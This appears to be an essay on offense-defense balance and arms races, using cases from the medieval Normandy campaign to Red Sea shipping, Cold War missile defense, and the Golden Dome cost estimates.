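In 1941 the Soviet Union often lost both land and the troops it needed to defend the next line. Stalin refused to abandon Kiev until after German tanks from north and south had met behind the city in September. Germany claimed about 665,000 prisoners there, and more than 600,000 the next month around Vyazma and Bryansk.

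When Germany attacked in the south in the summer of 1942, the Soviet high command let several armies pull back toward the Don and the Volga. The Germans advanced hundreds of kilometers but captured far fewer men than in the great encirclements of the year before. The retreat was only partly deliberate, since some units stayed too long and others fled. On July 28 Stalin issued Order No. 227, known as "Not a step back," which banned retreat without orders. He warned that the territory already lost had held more than 70 million people and produced over ten million tons of metal a year, and that further retreat would ruin the country.

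By November the German advance had produced a long, thin front, with weaker Romanian armies guarding the flanks of the force at Stalingrad. Soviet reserves broke through on both sides of the city and encircled more than 200,000 men.

In 1943 Soviet commanders expected a German attack on the bulge in the front around Kursk and chose to absorb it before striking back. Soldiers and civilians spent about three months building successive belts of trenches, minefields and anti-tank positions, and a large reserve force waited behind them. In July, German troops broke into the first belts but advanced only about 12 kilometers in the north and 35 in the south. Behind each belt they broke through was another, which gave the defenders time to bring up reserves. The Soviets also had far more men and tanks, which helped them stop the attack, though they lost more of both than the Germans did.

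To trade space for time, a defender needs enough depth to retreat into and an army that can get away. It also has to use the time better than the attacker does. The Soviet Union moved about 1,500 large factories east in the second half of 1941 and built far more tanks than Germany in 1942. Before 1967, Israel was only about 15 kilometers wide at its narrowest point, which left almost no space to trade. Even a country with enough space has to leave people behind when it retreats, and millions of Soviet civilians died under German occupation.

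## When have defenders abandoned ground to a stronger offense?

A retreat alone is poor evidence that offense was strong, because a defender may also leave ground that was never worth much to it. In the earlier example of a defender that had to pay for a base, the defender left only once m passed about 5.5. With less than a tenth as much at stake, it would have left even at m = 1.

### Siege guns in Normandy and Italy

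England had held Normandy for thirty years when Charles VII of France invaded in August 1449. By August 12, 1450 he had recovered the whole duchy, including about 60 towns and castles. Rouen, which had resisted Henry V of England for nearly six months in 1418–19, held out against Charles for only about three weeks. France counts as the attacker, although troops in English service had broken the truce earlier in 1449 by seizing a town in Brittany.

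Charles's artillery, under the brothers Jean and Gaspard Bureau, was probably the best in Europe. The height that made medieval walls hard to climb also made them easy to hit, and repeated fire at the base could bring down the masonry above. Many garrisons surrendered once the guns were in place. At Rouen the townspeople rose against the English, whose commander, the Duke of Somerset, agreed to pay a ransom and surrender several other strongholds in exchange for being allowed to leave.

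The collapse had other causes besides the guns. The English crown was about £372,000 in debt, its garrisons were small and badly paid, and the French destroyed its one relief army, of roughly 4,000 men, at Formigny in April 1450. Charles had also spent the previous few years building a standing army. He therefore had more arms as well as a higher m, and we can't tell from the speed of the campaign how much each contributed.

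In 1494 Charles VIII of France crossed the Alps and invaded Italy with wheeled bronze cannon that fired iron balls and could keep up with an army. The Florentine historian Francesco Guicciardini wrote that the cannon did in hours what had once taken days. Piero de' Medici, who ruled Florence, gave up the ports of Pisa and Livorno along with Sarzana and other border fortresses, though the French had failed to take Sarzana. In February 1495 French guns breached the Neapolitan castle of Monte San Giovanni within hours, though it was said to have withstood a seven-year siege. The French killed the garrison, other towns opened their gates, and Charles entered Naples two weeks later. Machiavelli joked that Charles had taken Italy with the chalk his officers used to mark the houses where soldiers would sleep.

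The Italian states first drove out Charles VIII of France through an alliance. Venice, Milan, the pope, Spain and the Holy Roman Emperor threatened his route home, so he left Naples in 1495, and by the end of 1496 his garrisons had lost almost all of the kingdom.

Better walls came more slowly. When French and Florentine troops attacked Pisa in 1500, their guns knocked down a long stretch of wall, but the Pisans had dug a ditch and built a bank of earth behind it, and the assault failed there. Over the next decades engineers developed this improvised defense into a new kind of fortress. Its walls were low, thick and backed with earth, so cannonballs did little damage. Pointed bastions stuck out from the walls, and guns on each bastion could fire across the ground in front of its neighbors. Attackers had to dig trenches toward the walls or starve the town, which could take years. The Spanish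 army needed more than three years to take Ostend in 1601–04.

These fortresses were very expensive. Rome planned a ring of 18 bastions but dropped the plan in 1542, when a single bastion cost 44,000 ducats. Siena started building new fortifications in 1553. They were unfinished when its enemies arrived the next year, and the city had too little money left for soldiers. It surrendered after 15 months.

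The arms race did not slow after 1494. The spending models hold m fixed, but Italian cities had found a way to lower it and spent heavily to do so. It is less certain how far they lowered it in the following decades. Fearon cites the political scientist Ted Hopf, who found that European wars were about as frequent in 1521–59 as in 1495–1521 and argued that the offense-defense balance had not changed much between the two periods. If Hopf is right, the new fortresses were too few at first to change the balance for Europe as a whole.

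### The Royal Navy leaves the German coast

In the wars against Napoleon, British ships waited just outside French ports so that no fleet could leave unseen. In the early 1900s, the Royal Navy still planned to do this to Germany, although mines, torpedoes and submarines had made an enemy's coast much more dangerous. In May 1904, Russian mines off Port Arthur sank two of Japan's six battleships in one day. The battleship *Dreadnought*, finished in 1906, cost about £1.8 million, as much as 36 of the small submarines Britain was then building. Destroyers watching the German coast would also have had to go home regularly for fuel and rest, so the navy would have needed two or three for every one on station.

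As late as August 1911, the First Sea Lord, Arthur Wilson, proposed a close blockade to the government. The Admiralty abandoned the idea in 1912 and planned instead to watch the North Sea with a line of cruisers and destroyers from Norway to the Netherlands. Exercises showed that an enemy could get through the line, and in July 1914 the Admiralty dropped that plan too. Under the new plan, British ships would close the English Channel and the gap between Scotland and Norway, and leave most of the sea between them empty.

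Britain can be seen as the attacker or the defender, depending on whether the fight was over the German coast or the water off it. A blockading fleet goes to the enemy's shore, and the weapons that kept it away were defending that shore, so Britain was an attacker that kept its fleet away because m was low. But Britain had long controlled those waters, and a German submarine that sank a British cruiser there was taking them away, which makes Britain the defender. Switching the roles of attacker and defender turns m into 1/m, even though the weapons are the same.

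Britain gave up little by leaving the German coast, because the British Isles lie across both routes from Germany to the Atlantic. The distant blockade cut off most of Germany's overseas trade without sending large ships near its minefields. But German cruisers could now cross the North Sea more easily, and in December 1914 they shelled three towns on the English coast, killing more than 100 people. The Admiralty already knew that closer patrols risked heavy losses. On September 22, 1914, one German submarine had sunk three old British cruisers off the Dutch coast in about an hour and a half, killing more than 1,400 men.

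The naval race continued as Britain retreated from the German coast, and the British naval budget rose from about £32 million in 1908–09 to more than £51 million in 1914–15. The retreat ended one use for warships, but Britain was buying battleships mainly to win a fleet action in the open sea. That was the most expensive use for warships, and neither side thought the outcome of such a battle was settled.

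### Russian warships leave Sevastopol

Russia is the attacker in its war with Ukraine as a whole, but it was the defender in the contest for the naval base at Sevastopol. Ukraine used the same missiles and drone boats defensively, to help protect its coast, and offensively, to strike ships in a Crimean harbor.

Russia had invested heavily in its Black Sea Fleet. Before the invasion, it was probably the most modern and powerful of Russia's fleets in the Black, Baltic and Caspian seas, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Black Sea Fleet in the Special Military Operation in Ukraine* (2024). Ukraine lost its own navy within weeks. It then sank the Russian flagship *Moskva* with shore-based missiles in April 2022, and later used drone boats that cost $220,000 to $280,000 each, according to *Tactical Fruit Flies and a Strategic Petri Dish* (Caverley and Petersen, 2025).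 The Kennan Institute valued the *Moskva* at as much as $750 million, which is 30 times the price of a hundred drone boats at $250,000 each.

That comparison overstates what the drones achieved. They did not sink the *Moskva*, and many drones fail for each one that hits. Caverley and Petersen argue that Ukraine's success depended on the threat from its shore-based missiles, which kept Russian ships out of the western Black Sea and let the drones operate there. Conditions were also unusually good for drones. The sea is small and fairly calm, Ukraine had good intelligence and satellite links, and Turkey used its control of the straits to keep out Russian reinforcements, so Russia could not simply replace the ships it lost.

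By late 2023 Russia had moved most of its Black Sea Fleet to Novorossiysk, about 340 kilometers to the east, after more than 240 years in Crimea, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Warships reported damaged or destroyed by Ukraine absent from Russia’s Navy Day* (2024). In July 2024 the Ukrainian navy announced that the last Russian patrol ship was leaving Crimea. The navy's spokesman said that only support vessels and five landing ships under repair remained, according to UNN's *Russian patrol ship, which was withdrawn from Crimea yesterday, entered the basing*.

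Caverley and Petersen consider the loss of the Sevastopol base greater than the loss of any ship. The base could load and service the fleet's Kalibr cruise missiles, and in 2025 it was unclear whether Russia could do that anywhere else in the region. But they think Russia stopped contesting the western Black Sea with surface ships mainly because it no longer needed to, since it could still hit Ukrainian cities from farther away and its army needed the money more. So Russia left partly because the harbor was hard to defend and partly because it could manage without it. Russia gave up the harbor as a base for its warships but kept Crimea and continued spending to defend it.

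By mid-2023, Ukraine was exporting grain by sea again. Clare (2025), in *A Navy of Necessity*, credits this to drone boats that Ukraine fielded quickly, without waiting until they could overcome every possible countermeasure. Caverley and Petersen say the trade also depends on Russian restraint. Russia can still strike merchant ships with missiles but has mostly chosen not to, and Ukraine has mostly spared Russian merchant ships in return.

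After the fleet moved, Ukraine extended its reach and kept attacking. In December 2025 a Ukrainian underwater drone hit a submarine moored at Novorossiysk. On August 12, 2026, Ukraine attacked the base there with missiles and drones, and in September its drone boats struck the port of Sochi, farther down the coast, for the first time (Howard Altman, *Ukrainian Sea Drones Strike Russian Black Sea Resort Town Of Sochi*, 2026).

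Radio Svoboda's *Після удару по Новоросійську* (After the strike on Novorossiysk) put the damage from the August attack at a third of the fleet's missile capacity. Axe (2026) reported in *The Battered Russian Black Sea Fleet Can Still Launch Dozens of Cruise* that a corvette still fired eight Kalibrs a week later, and that as many as three ships fired 22 on November 20. He counts 20 of the fleet's 60 large ships as sunk or damaged.

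Russia has been working on its defenses and copying Ukraine's methods. Simple barriers reduced the damage from drone boats in its harbors, though its ships at sea remained vulnerable. In January 2026, the British defense ministry thought the Russian navy was trying to close the gap in both drone boats and ways to stop them, according to The Strategist's *Copying Ukraine, Russia has begun using uncrewed boats at sea*. By October, Russia was rapidly expanding its naval drone programs (StrategyPage, *Russia*, 2026). Russian warships have not returned to Sevastopol in strength, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) called Ukraine's success "a temporary balance, not a permanent outcome."

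### Merchant ships leave the Red Sea

The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea in November 2023, and by January 2025 they had attacked more than 100 merchant ships and sunk two. The Houthis were the attackers, since the merchant ships threatened no one, but they used weapons much like those that Ukraine uses to protect its coast.

Container lines began sending their ships around southern Africa instead of through the Suez Canal in December 2023. MarineLink's *Suez Canal Container Ship Transits Rebound* (2026) reports figures from the shipping association BIMCO in TEU, the capacity to carry one 20-foot container. Ships with a combined capacity of about 1,290,000 TEU passed through the canal each week in 2023. From February 2024 to mid-2026, the weekly average was 141,000 TEU, about 11% of the earlier level.

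Most ships that used the Red Sea route got through safely, so offense was not overwhelming, but shipping lines had little to gain from staying. The detour adds about ten days each way and up to $1 million in fuel per round trip, though avoiding the canal saves several hundred thousand dollars in tolls per passage. In early 2024, insurers were charging as much as 1% of a ship's value for one trip through the Red Sea, or $1.5 million for a $150 million ship, so the insurance alone could cost more than the detour.

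The detour even helped the shipping lines as a group. BIMCO estimates that it raised global demand for container ships by about 10%, which pushed up freight rates. The Danish line Maersk made an operating profit of $6.5 billion in 2024, up from $3.9 billion the year before. The companies that decided to leave bore little of the loss, while customers paid more for shipping and Egypt's canal revenue fell from about $10 billion to $4 billion.

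Navies made the opposite choice. By January 2025 the US Navy had fired 120 SM-2 and 80 SM-6 interceptors in the Red Sea. At about $2 million per SM-2 and $4 million per SM-6, these were worth over half a billion dollars. The drones they faced were far cheaper, with estimates from about $2,000 for a small one to $20,000–50,000 for a long-range model like the Iranian Shahed. The table gives approximate prices and assumes that every shot hits.

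| Attacking drone | Interceptor | Defender's cost per dollar of drone |
|---|---|---|
| Small drone, $2,000 | SM-2 missile, $2 million | $1,000 |
| Shahed type, $20,000–50,000 | SM-2 missile, $2 million | $40–100 |
| Shahed type, $20,000–50,000 | Guided rocket from a fighter, $30,000 | $0.60–1.50 |
| Shahed type, $20,000–50,000 | Interceptor drone, $3,000 | $0.06–0.15 |

The choice of interceptor matters more than the price of the drone. These figures leave out the cost of the ships and aircraft that carry the interceptors, and the value of what the interceptors protect. Ships also often fire two missiles at one target. A destroyer costs about $2 billion, so it may be sensible to fire a $2 million missile at a $2,000 drone to protect one. This is harder to sustain over a long campaign, because a destroyer has fewer than a hundred launch cells and normally has to return to port to refill them.

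American interceptors and air strikes did not bring the container lines back to the Suez Canal. The United States bombed Yemen for seven weeks in the spring of 2025, spending more than $1 billion, and stopped when Oman arranged a truce covering American ships. Large numbers of container ships began to return only after July 2026, when Maersk and its German partner Hapag-Lloyd moved one of their services back to the canal. In the first two weeks of October, weekly capacity through the canal averaged 753,000 TEU, just over half the level at the same time in 2023. The French line CMA CGM had sent some ships through all along. Ship & Bunker's *Container Lines Shift 63% of Far East-Europe Capacity Back to Suez Canal* lists only two of the ten largest carriers, Evergreen and ZIM, as still avoiding the canal in mid-October.

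Container lines returned to the Suez route while the Houthis were getting stronger. In July 2026 the Houthis declared a blockade of Saudi Arabia and said they had hit two Saudi oil tankers, and several other tankers turned around (MarineLink, *Houthis Claim Attack on Saudi Tankers in Red Sea*, 2026). Only eleven commodity ships passed through Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea, on July 26 (Tan, *Red Sea shipping slows after Houthi attack on Saudi Arabia, data shows*, 2026). In September the Houthis captured the port of Mocha and moved onto islands around the strait. But they limited their blockade to Saudi ships and told American officials that they would leave American and Israeli ships alone (gCaptain, *Container Shipping Returns to Suez Despite Rising Red Sea Risks*, 2026).

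Most container ships were safer because the Houthis had chosen narrower targets, not because anyone had learned to defend the strait cheaply. The shipping lines have kept the option of leaving again. Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd are moving three more of their main Asia–Europe services back to the Suez Canal between December 2026 and January 2027, but only if the Red Sea stays stable (Schuler, 2026, *Maersk, Hapag-Lloyd Expand Suez Canal Return With Three More Gemini Services*). On November 30 the Houthis offered Saudi Arabia a ceasefire that would end blockades on both sides, but the Saudis had not yet replied when Hürriyet Daily News published *Houthis offer ceasefire proposal to Saudi Arabia*.

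### Hopeless ground and cheap ground

The best guide to why a defender abandoned ground is how much it lost by leaving. A defender that lost a lot probably thought it could not hold on, while even a moderate threat would have been enough to make a defender leave if it lost little.

| Defender | What it gave up | What leaving cost | More likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, 1449–50 | Normandy | A rich province and its best base in France | Could not hold it |
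| Florence, 1494 | Border fortresses, Pisa and Livorno | Pisa broke away, and Florence needed until 1509 to retake it | Thought it could not hold them |
| Britain, 1912–14 | Waters off the German coast | Easier German raids on English towns | Could do without them |
| Russia, 2023–24 | Sevastopol as a fleet base | A missile base and control of the western Black Sea | Both |
| Container lines, from December 2023 | The Red Sea route | Longer voyages, mostly at customers' expense | Could do without it |

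Only the English and Florentine retreats look like cases where defenders gave up valuable ground because the offense was too strong to resist, and Florence decided more out of fear of the French guns than from a test of them. The container lines' retreat is the clearest recent one, but it provides almost no evidence about m.

None of the retreats clearly slowed the wider arms race. France went on to drive the English out of Gascony by 1453. Italian cities built fortresses, Britain and Germany built battleships, and Russia and Ukraine are building more drones. But spending on the abandoned ground did fall. Britain bought no fleet to sit off the German coast, and the container lines did not arm their ships. The models describe a contest over a single prize with a fixed m, but real rivals can move their money to another prize or spend it on changing m.

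### Defenders who stayed

These five retreats cannot show how often strong offense makes defenders leave, because a search for retreats misses the defenders who stayed. They also cannot show that a higher m made leaving more likely. Showing that would require comparing these defenders with similar ones who faced weaker attackers, using a measure of m that does not depend on who won. Each retreat also has other plausible causes, such as English debt or the Turkish straits.

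Constantinople is a counterexample. In 1453, the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II attacked the city with some of the largest guns in the world and perhaps ten times as many men as its defenders, who numbered about 7,000. He offered to let Emperor Constantine XI leave safely if he gave up the city. Constantine refused, and his men filled the breaches with earth and timber every night until the city fell after 53 days. Constantine had almost nowhere left to retreat to, so giving up the city would have meant losing nearly everything.

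Britain's response to submarines in the First World War distinguishes the two reasons for leaving more clearly than any of the five retreats, because the same defender faced the same weapon in two places. Britain had given up the waters off Germany, which it could do without, but it could not give up the Atlantic, because much of its food came across it. In April 1917 German submarines sank about 860,000 tons of shipping. Britain responded by spending more on defense. It grouped merchant ships into convoys, added escorts and aircraft, and laid huge minefields with American help. By the fall of 1918 monthly losses had dropped below 200,000 tons.

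Ukraine cannot move its cities out of range of Russian missiles and drones, so it has kept defending them even when short of interceptors. Axe reported that in the attack of November 20, 2026, Ukraine had so few of its best interceptors that most of Russia's 117 cruise and ballistic missiles got through. Against slower drones, Ukraine uses cheaper interceptor drones, which cost a few thousand dollars each. With these it can spend less than Russia on each drone shot down, but they are too slow to catch ballistic missiles.

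## Why did the missile race continue after the superpowers left their cities undefended?

Like Ukraine, the United States and the Soviet Union could not move their cities out of missile range, and in 1972 they agreed to leave almost all of them without missile defenses. Their strategic warheads, meaning those intended to reach the other's homeland, still rose from about 8,000 in 1972 to more than 20,000 in 1990. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a very large offensive advantage slows an arms race. Neither side needed the extra warheads to destroy cities, but the two were also competing over whether each could destroy the other's missiles before launch.

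### What it cost to add a warhead and to stop one

In 1966 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the US armed services, wanted to build Nike-X, a missile defense with two kinds of nuclear-armed interceptor. Spartan would attack warheads in space, hundreds of miles away, and Sprint would try to catch the rest within about 25 miles of its launch site. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, opposed using Nike-X to protect cities from the Soviet Union. His *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, from late 1966, compared two versions of the system. He expected a Soviet first strike to kill about 100 million Americans if neither was built.

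| | Lighter version | Heavier version |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with Sprint defenses | 25 | 50 |
| Interceptors | 2,300 | 8,500 |
| Cost to build | $9.9 billion | $19.4 billion |
| American deaths if the Soviet Union did not respond | 15 million | 10 million |
| American deaths if it added 200 mobile missiles (lighter) or 650 (heavier) | 90 million | 75 million |

McNamara expected the Soviet Union to have between 1,083 and 1,608 missile warheads by 1976, so the heavier version would have cost $12 million to $18 million per Soviet warhead. He thought the final cost would be 50% to 100% higher.

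Adding a warhead could be much cheaper than adding an interceptor. The United States was developing Poseidon, a submarine missile that could drop each of its warheads on a different target. In another draft memorandum to Johnson, McNamara put the program's cost at $3.2 billion for 1968–72. With ten warheads on each of 496 missiles, that is about $650,000 per warhead, not counting the submarines, which the navy already had. McNamara estimated that the interceptors the Soviet Union was placing around Moscow cost at least $15 million each.

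But some ways of adding warheads cost more. McNamara also estimated what the Soviet Union would have to spend on mobile land-based missiles to offset an American defense. His estimate depended on how many Americans Soviet leaders thought they had to be able to kill to deter an attack.

| Deaths needed for deterrence | Soviet cost to offset $1 of American defense | Cost-exchange ratio for the United States |
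|---|---|---|
| 22 million | $0.25 | 4 |
| 33 million | $0.50 | 2 |
| 44 million | $1.00 | 1 |
| 55 million | $1.25 | 0.8 |
| 66 million | $1.67 | 0.6 |

The Soviet buildup that McNamara used as his example would have let the Soviet Union kill at least 70 million Americans in retaliation. A buildup that large was at the expensive end of his own table, where defense was cheaper than offense. His argument therefore depended on Soviet leaders paying whatever it cost to keep their deterrent, which he considered virtually certain, and didn't require offense to be cheaper. When he made the case publicly in September 1967, he said the problem was that the Soviet Union would build enough missiles to cancel out the defense, not the money, according to a summary of the *U.S. Department of Defense Press Release* (1967).

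According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, the Joint Chiefs thought saving some lives would justify the expense. A Defense Science Board (1966) task force argued that even partial protection would leave Soviet leaders unsure that they could destroy American cities. Both arguments have some merit, since McNamara could not know how the Soviet Union would respond. But if it responded as he expected, the heavier system would have saved 25 million out of 100 million people, rather than 90 million.

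### Retaliation in place of a shield

Both governments left their cities without missile defenses but still spent heavily to protect them, by building weapons that could destroy the other side's cities. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), McNamara called this "assured destruction," the ability to inflict unacceptable damage even after a surprise attack. An attacker could be certain of destroying an undefended city and still have no reason to try, because the losses from war would exceed the value of even a certain victory.

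Retaliation is also easier than defense. One warhead can destroy a city, so a shield has to stop nearly all of them, while a retaliating state needs only some of its weapons to get through. The United States had more than 2,200 nuclear weapons on alert in 1967. McNamara estimated that 400 of them could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. To leave fewer than 400, a surprise attack would have had to destroy more than 80% of the alert force.

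The threat of nuclear retaliation protects a whole country better than it protects outlying territory, because few people would believe that a government would start a nuclear war over a small loss. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 even though Britain had nuclear weapons, and Britain had to send a fleet to retake the islands.

It also took time to persuade Soviet leaders that defending cities was dangerous. A country that could block retaliation could attack without fear of it, so each side's defenses threatened the other. At a summit in June 1967, McNamara argued against such defenses to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. Kosygin, whom the National Security Archive (2021) describes as "bemused," saw nothing wrong with weapons that only protected people.

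### The treaty that limited defenses

In May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It let each defend two areas, its capital and one field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors per area. In 1974 they reduced the limit to one area each. The Soviet Union kept its defense of Moscow. The United States chose a silo field in North Dakota and closed the site in 1976, a few months after it became fully operational.

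The race to defend cities against missiles therefore nearly stopped, as the models of extreme offensive advantage predict. But offensive advantage alone, without a treaty, had not stopped it. In the late 1960s both countries were preparing or building defenses that they knew a large attack could overwhelm. The Soviet Union also kept spending on defenses against bombers, although American officials generally agreed that about 85% of American bombers could get through. A government may keep paying for a poor defense because it misjudges the odds or wants to protect at least its capital.

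A companion agreement to the ABM Treaty froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry.

| Strategic warheads | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | About 5,700 | About 2,500 |
| 1990 | 10,563 | 10,271 |

The United States had about 1,700 long-range missiles in both 1967 and 1990, but by 1990 they carried 8,210 warheads. The 1990 figures follow the START treaty's counting rules, which counted fewer weapons on bombers than they could carry, so the total number of weapons probably grew by more than the figures show.

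American officials had first justified many of these warheads as a way to get past Soviet defenses. As early as 1966, McNamara's plans called for 6,931 missile warheads by 1976, in case the Soviet Union built defenses around all its major cities. The treaty ruled out those defenses, but the United States kept adding warheads.

McNamara blamed an "action-reaction phenomenon," in which each side's buildup triggers the other's. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter dismissed this as a tautology. Harold Brown, a later defense secretary, observed that the Soviet Union built up whether or not the United States did. Michael Krepon's *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014) quotes Wohlstetter and Brown, as well as McNamara's 1962 recommendation to President Kennedy to take any reasonable estimate of the strategic forces required and buy twice as much. A government that plans this way may keep buying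 warheads long after they stop adding to its security.

### Missiles against missiles

Putting several warheads on a missile helped it get past defenses, but it also made a first strike against missile silos more rewarding. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses up two missiles for every one it destroys, so striking first leaves it with fewer missiles than its opponent. With three warheads per missile, it can destroy all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles, and with ten, it needs only 200.

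In the contest to destroy each other's missiles, m is the number of enemy missiles that one attacking missile can destroy. It rises from 0.5 to 1.5 to 5 as the number of warheads per missile rises from one to three to ten. In the spending models, spending peaks near m = 1, and the contest passed through that point as both sides adopted missiles with several accurate warheads. Extra warheads were still useful against enemy missiles, although they would have been useless against cities that each side could already destroy.

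In the worst case in McNamara's 1966 memorandum, 90 of America's 1,000 Minuteman missiles would survive a surprise attack in 1974, down from 710 in 1970. This case assumed that the Soviet Union would put six accurate warheads on each of its largest missiles sooner than intelligence agencies expected.

Both countries also worked to protect their second-strike capability. They strengthened silos and kept missile submarines at sea, and the Soviet Union also put missiles on trucks and trains. Submarines gave the defender a large advantage because an attacker had to find them first. By 1990, about 70% of American missile warheads were on submarines, so the United States could have retaliated even if it had lost every silo.

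| Contest | Who had the advantage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles against defended cities | The attacker, by a very wide margin | The United States closed its only site, and the Soviet Union kept one around Moscow. |
| Missiles against silos | The defender at first, then increasingly the attacker | Both sides added thousands of warheads. |
| Attacks on submarines and mobile missiles | Usually the defender | Both sides kept forces that could survive a first strike. |

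The models explain the first two rows better than the third. If submarines made retaliation as secure as it appears, a much smaller force would have been enough, and vulnerable silos should have mattered less. Fear of the worst case, rivalry among the armed services and the wish not to look inferior kept the totals high. The totals fell steeply only after the Cold War ended, when both sides had less reason to expect a war, although missiles had not become much easier to stop.

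### A test for when defense is worth building

President Reagan reopened the question of defending cities in 1983 with the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program that critics called "Star Wars." Two years later his arms control adviser, Paul Nitze, said that any defenses it produced should be deployed only if they worked, could survive an attack, and were "cost-effective at the margin." This last condition, often called the Nitze criterion, means that extending the defense must cost less than expanding the offense enough to overcome it, so the cost-exchange ratio must be below 1.

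The criterion was meant to prevent an arms race as well as save money. The State Department's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) argued that an opponent would have little reason to build an extra missile if it cost more than the defense needed to stop it. The survival condition had a similar purpose, because fragile defenses would tempt an enemy to strike them early in a crisis.

For an example that fails the test, suppose a country has 50 cities, each with enough Sprint interceptors to stop one warhead. The attacker adds one warhead, which it can aim at any city. Because Sprints protect only the area around them, the defender has to add another Sprint at every city. By McNamara's figures, 50 Sprints would cost about $21 million, while a Poseidon warhead would cost $650,000. The defender pays about $33 for every dollar the attacker spends, not counting radars.

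The same interceptors can pass the test if they protect missiles. Suppose a country has 1,000 silos but needs only 100 missiles to survive. It secretly chooses 100 silos and assigns a Sprint to each. An attacker with one warhead for every silo doesn't know which are protected, so it needs another 1,000 warheads to destroy every silo. At the same prices, the attacker pays $650 million to overcome $42 million of interceptors, so the defender spends about 7 cents for each dollar the attacker spends.

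Both examples assume that every interceptor hits and every unblocked warhead destroys its target. A real defense of silos also needs radars, which the enemy can attack first. In McNamara's worst case for 1974, a light nationwide defense with about $660 million in additions to protect the silos would have raised the number of surviving Minuteman missiles from 90 to 280, or to about 190 if the Soviet Union hit the radars first. A country can still retaliate with 190 missiles, but saving only a fifth of its cities would leave it in ruins.

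Supporters of Reagan's program thought technology would change the costs. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* cited cheaper fiber optics and better computing. Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Nitze's Strategic Concept* (2010), calls the conditions a clever political move, because the program could not meet them and its supporters could hardly object to such sensible requirements. The United States never deployed the planned shield.

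### Golden Dome

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and built a small defense aimed mainly at North Korea. On January 27, 2025, President Trump ordered a much larger one, now called Golden Dome, to protect the country from ballistic, cruise and hypersonic missiles. In a letter asking the Congressional Budget Office for a cost estimate, Senator Jeff Merkley called the order a fundamental change in policy because it explicitly aimed to counter Russian and Chinese nuclear forces.

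Trump first put the cost of Golden Dome at $175 billion and said the system would be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029, according to AP's *Trump's Golden Dome estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). The official figure has since risen to $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimates a cost of about $1.2 trillion over 20 years in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026).

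Independent estimates vary because they assume different systems. According to Washington Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026), Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute calculated that roughly $1 trillion could buy enough space-based interceptors to stop five ballistic missiles soon after launch, along with defenses against other weapons. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Missing the Mark* (2026), a critical review, cites $3.6 trillion for an expansive system and more than $6 trillion for a robust set of space interceptors alone.

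Space interceptors account for most of CBO's total. They would try to hit a missile during the three to five minutes when its engines are burning, before it can release warheads and decoys. An interceptor has to be close to the launch site to reach the missile in time, but satellites in low orbit keep moving, so most are out of range at any moment. To keep about 20 in range, enough for two shots at each of ten missiles, CBO assumed 7,800 in orbit. Each would last about five years, so the United States would have to launch roughly 30,000 over 20 years. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* gives the cost of this layer as $743 billion, or about $74 billion for each of the ten missiles.

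In 2024 the Pentagon expected some 650 new Sentinel missiles to cost about $141 billion, or a little over $200 million each, including much of the work on silos and command centers. If launching ten more missiles together from the same area required the defender to add 7,800 interceptors, the defender would pay about $350 for every dollar the attacker spent. To pass Nitze's test, each interceptor satellite would have to cost about $70,000 instead of the $22 million that CBO assumed. Cheaper rockets would help little, because launches make up less than 5% of the cost.

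General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, says outside analysts get such large numbers by multiplying the cost of older systems, which his program is not building (NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026)). CBO agrees that it priced a hypothetical system, because the Pentagon has not published its design, and that the official figure may cover a shorter period. The missile defense analyst Tom Karako told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that CBO had to assume the number and type of interceptors. But Guetlein told Congress in April 2026 that space interceptors might prove too expensive (Defense One's *Space-based missile defense may cost too much* (2026)). A system without space interceptors would be cheaper, but it would have to deal with warheads and decoys after the missile had released them.

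The dispute was still unresolved in the fall. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reports that at a hearing on September 29, Senator Angus King said nationwide coverage appeared to be out of reach and asked who would be protected. The program had first briefed CBO only five days earlier. Congress had provided $24.4 billion the previous year, and the administration had requested another $17.5 billion.

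Some critics think even a well-funded system would fail. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, argue that Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures, and that space interceptors would be expensive but brittle. An attacker could, for example, destroy a few satellites to open a gap and then launch through it.

In *Golden Dome*, Bryan Clark makes a different case for the program, arguing that critics should compare its cost with that of the present policy of threatening massive nuclear retaliation. This is a fair challenge to anyone who looks only at budgets, since deterrence could fail and a partial defense might then save many lives. But Golden Dome would not replace retaliation unless it could stop a large attack, and CBO's version could not stop one from Russia or China.

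### Small arsenals and large ones

The case for missile defense is strongest against a country with few missiles. McNamara opposed a heavy defense against the Soviet Union but thought a light one against China might be worth its cost. China had no long-range missiles yet. He estimated that if it built 25, a system costing about $3.5 billion could cut American deaths in an attack from 5 million to almost none. If it built 75, the system could cut deaths from 10 million to 1 million. He announced a $5 billion version of this defense in the same 1967 speech in which he warned about an arms race.

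A limited defense can be worthwhile even if it fails Nitze's test, which compares prices but not what each side can afford. The American economy is about a thousand times larger than North Korea's. With its 44 ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California, the United States could engage 11 incoming missiles if it fired four at each. If interceptors cost $100 million each, preparing for ten more missiles would cost $4 billion. North Korea could probably build those missiles for much less, but the United States could still afford to respond. It could not keep responding at $74 billion per missile. CBO warned that a regional opponent might build more missiles or better decoys once the defense was in place.

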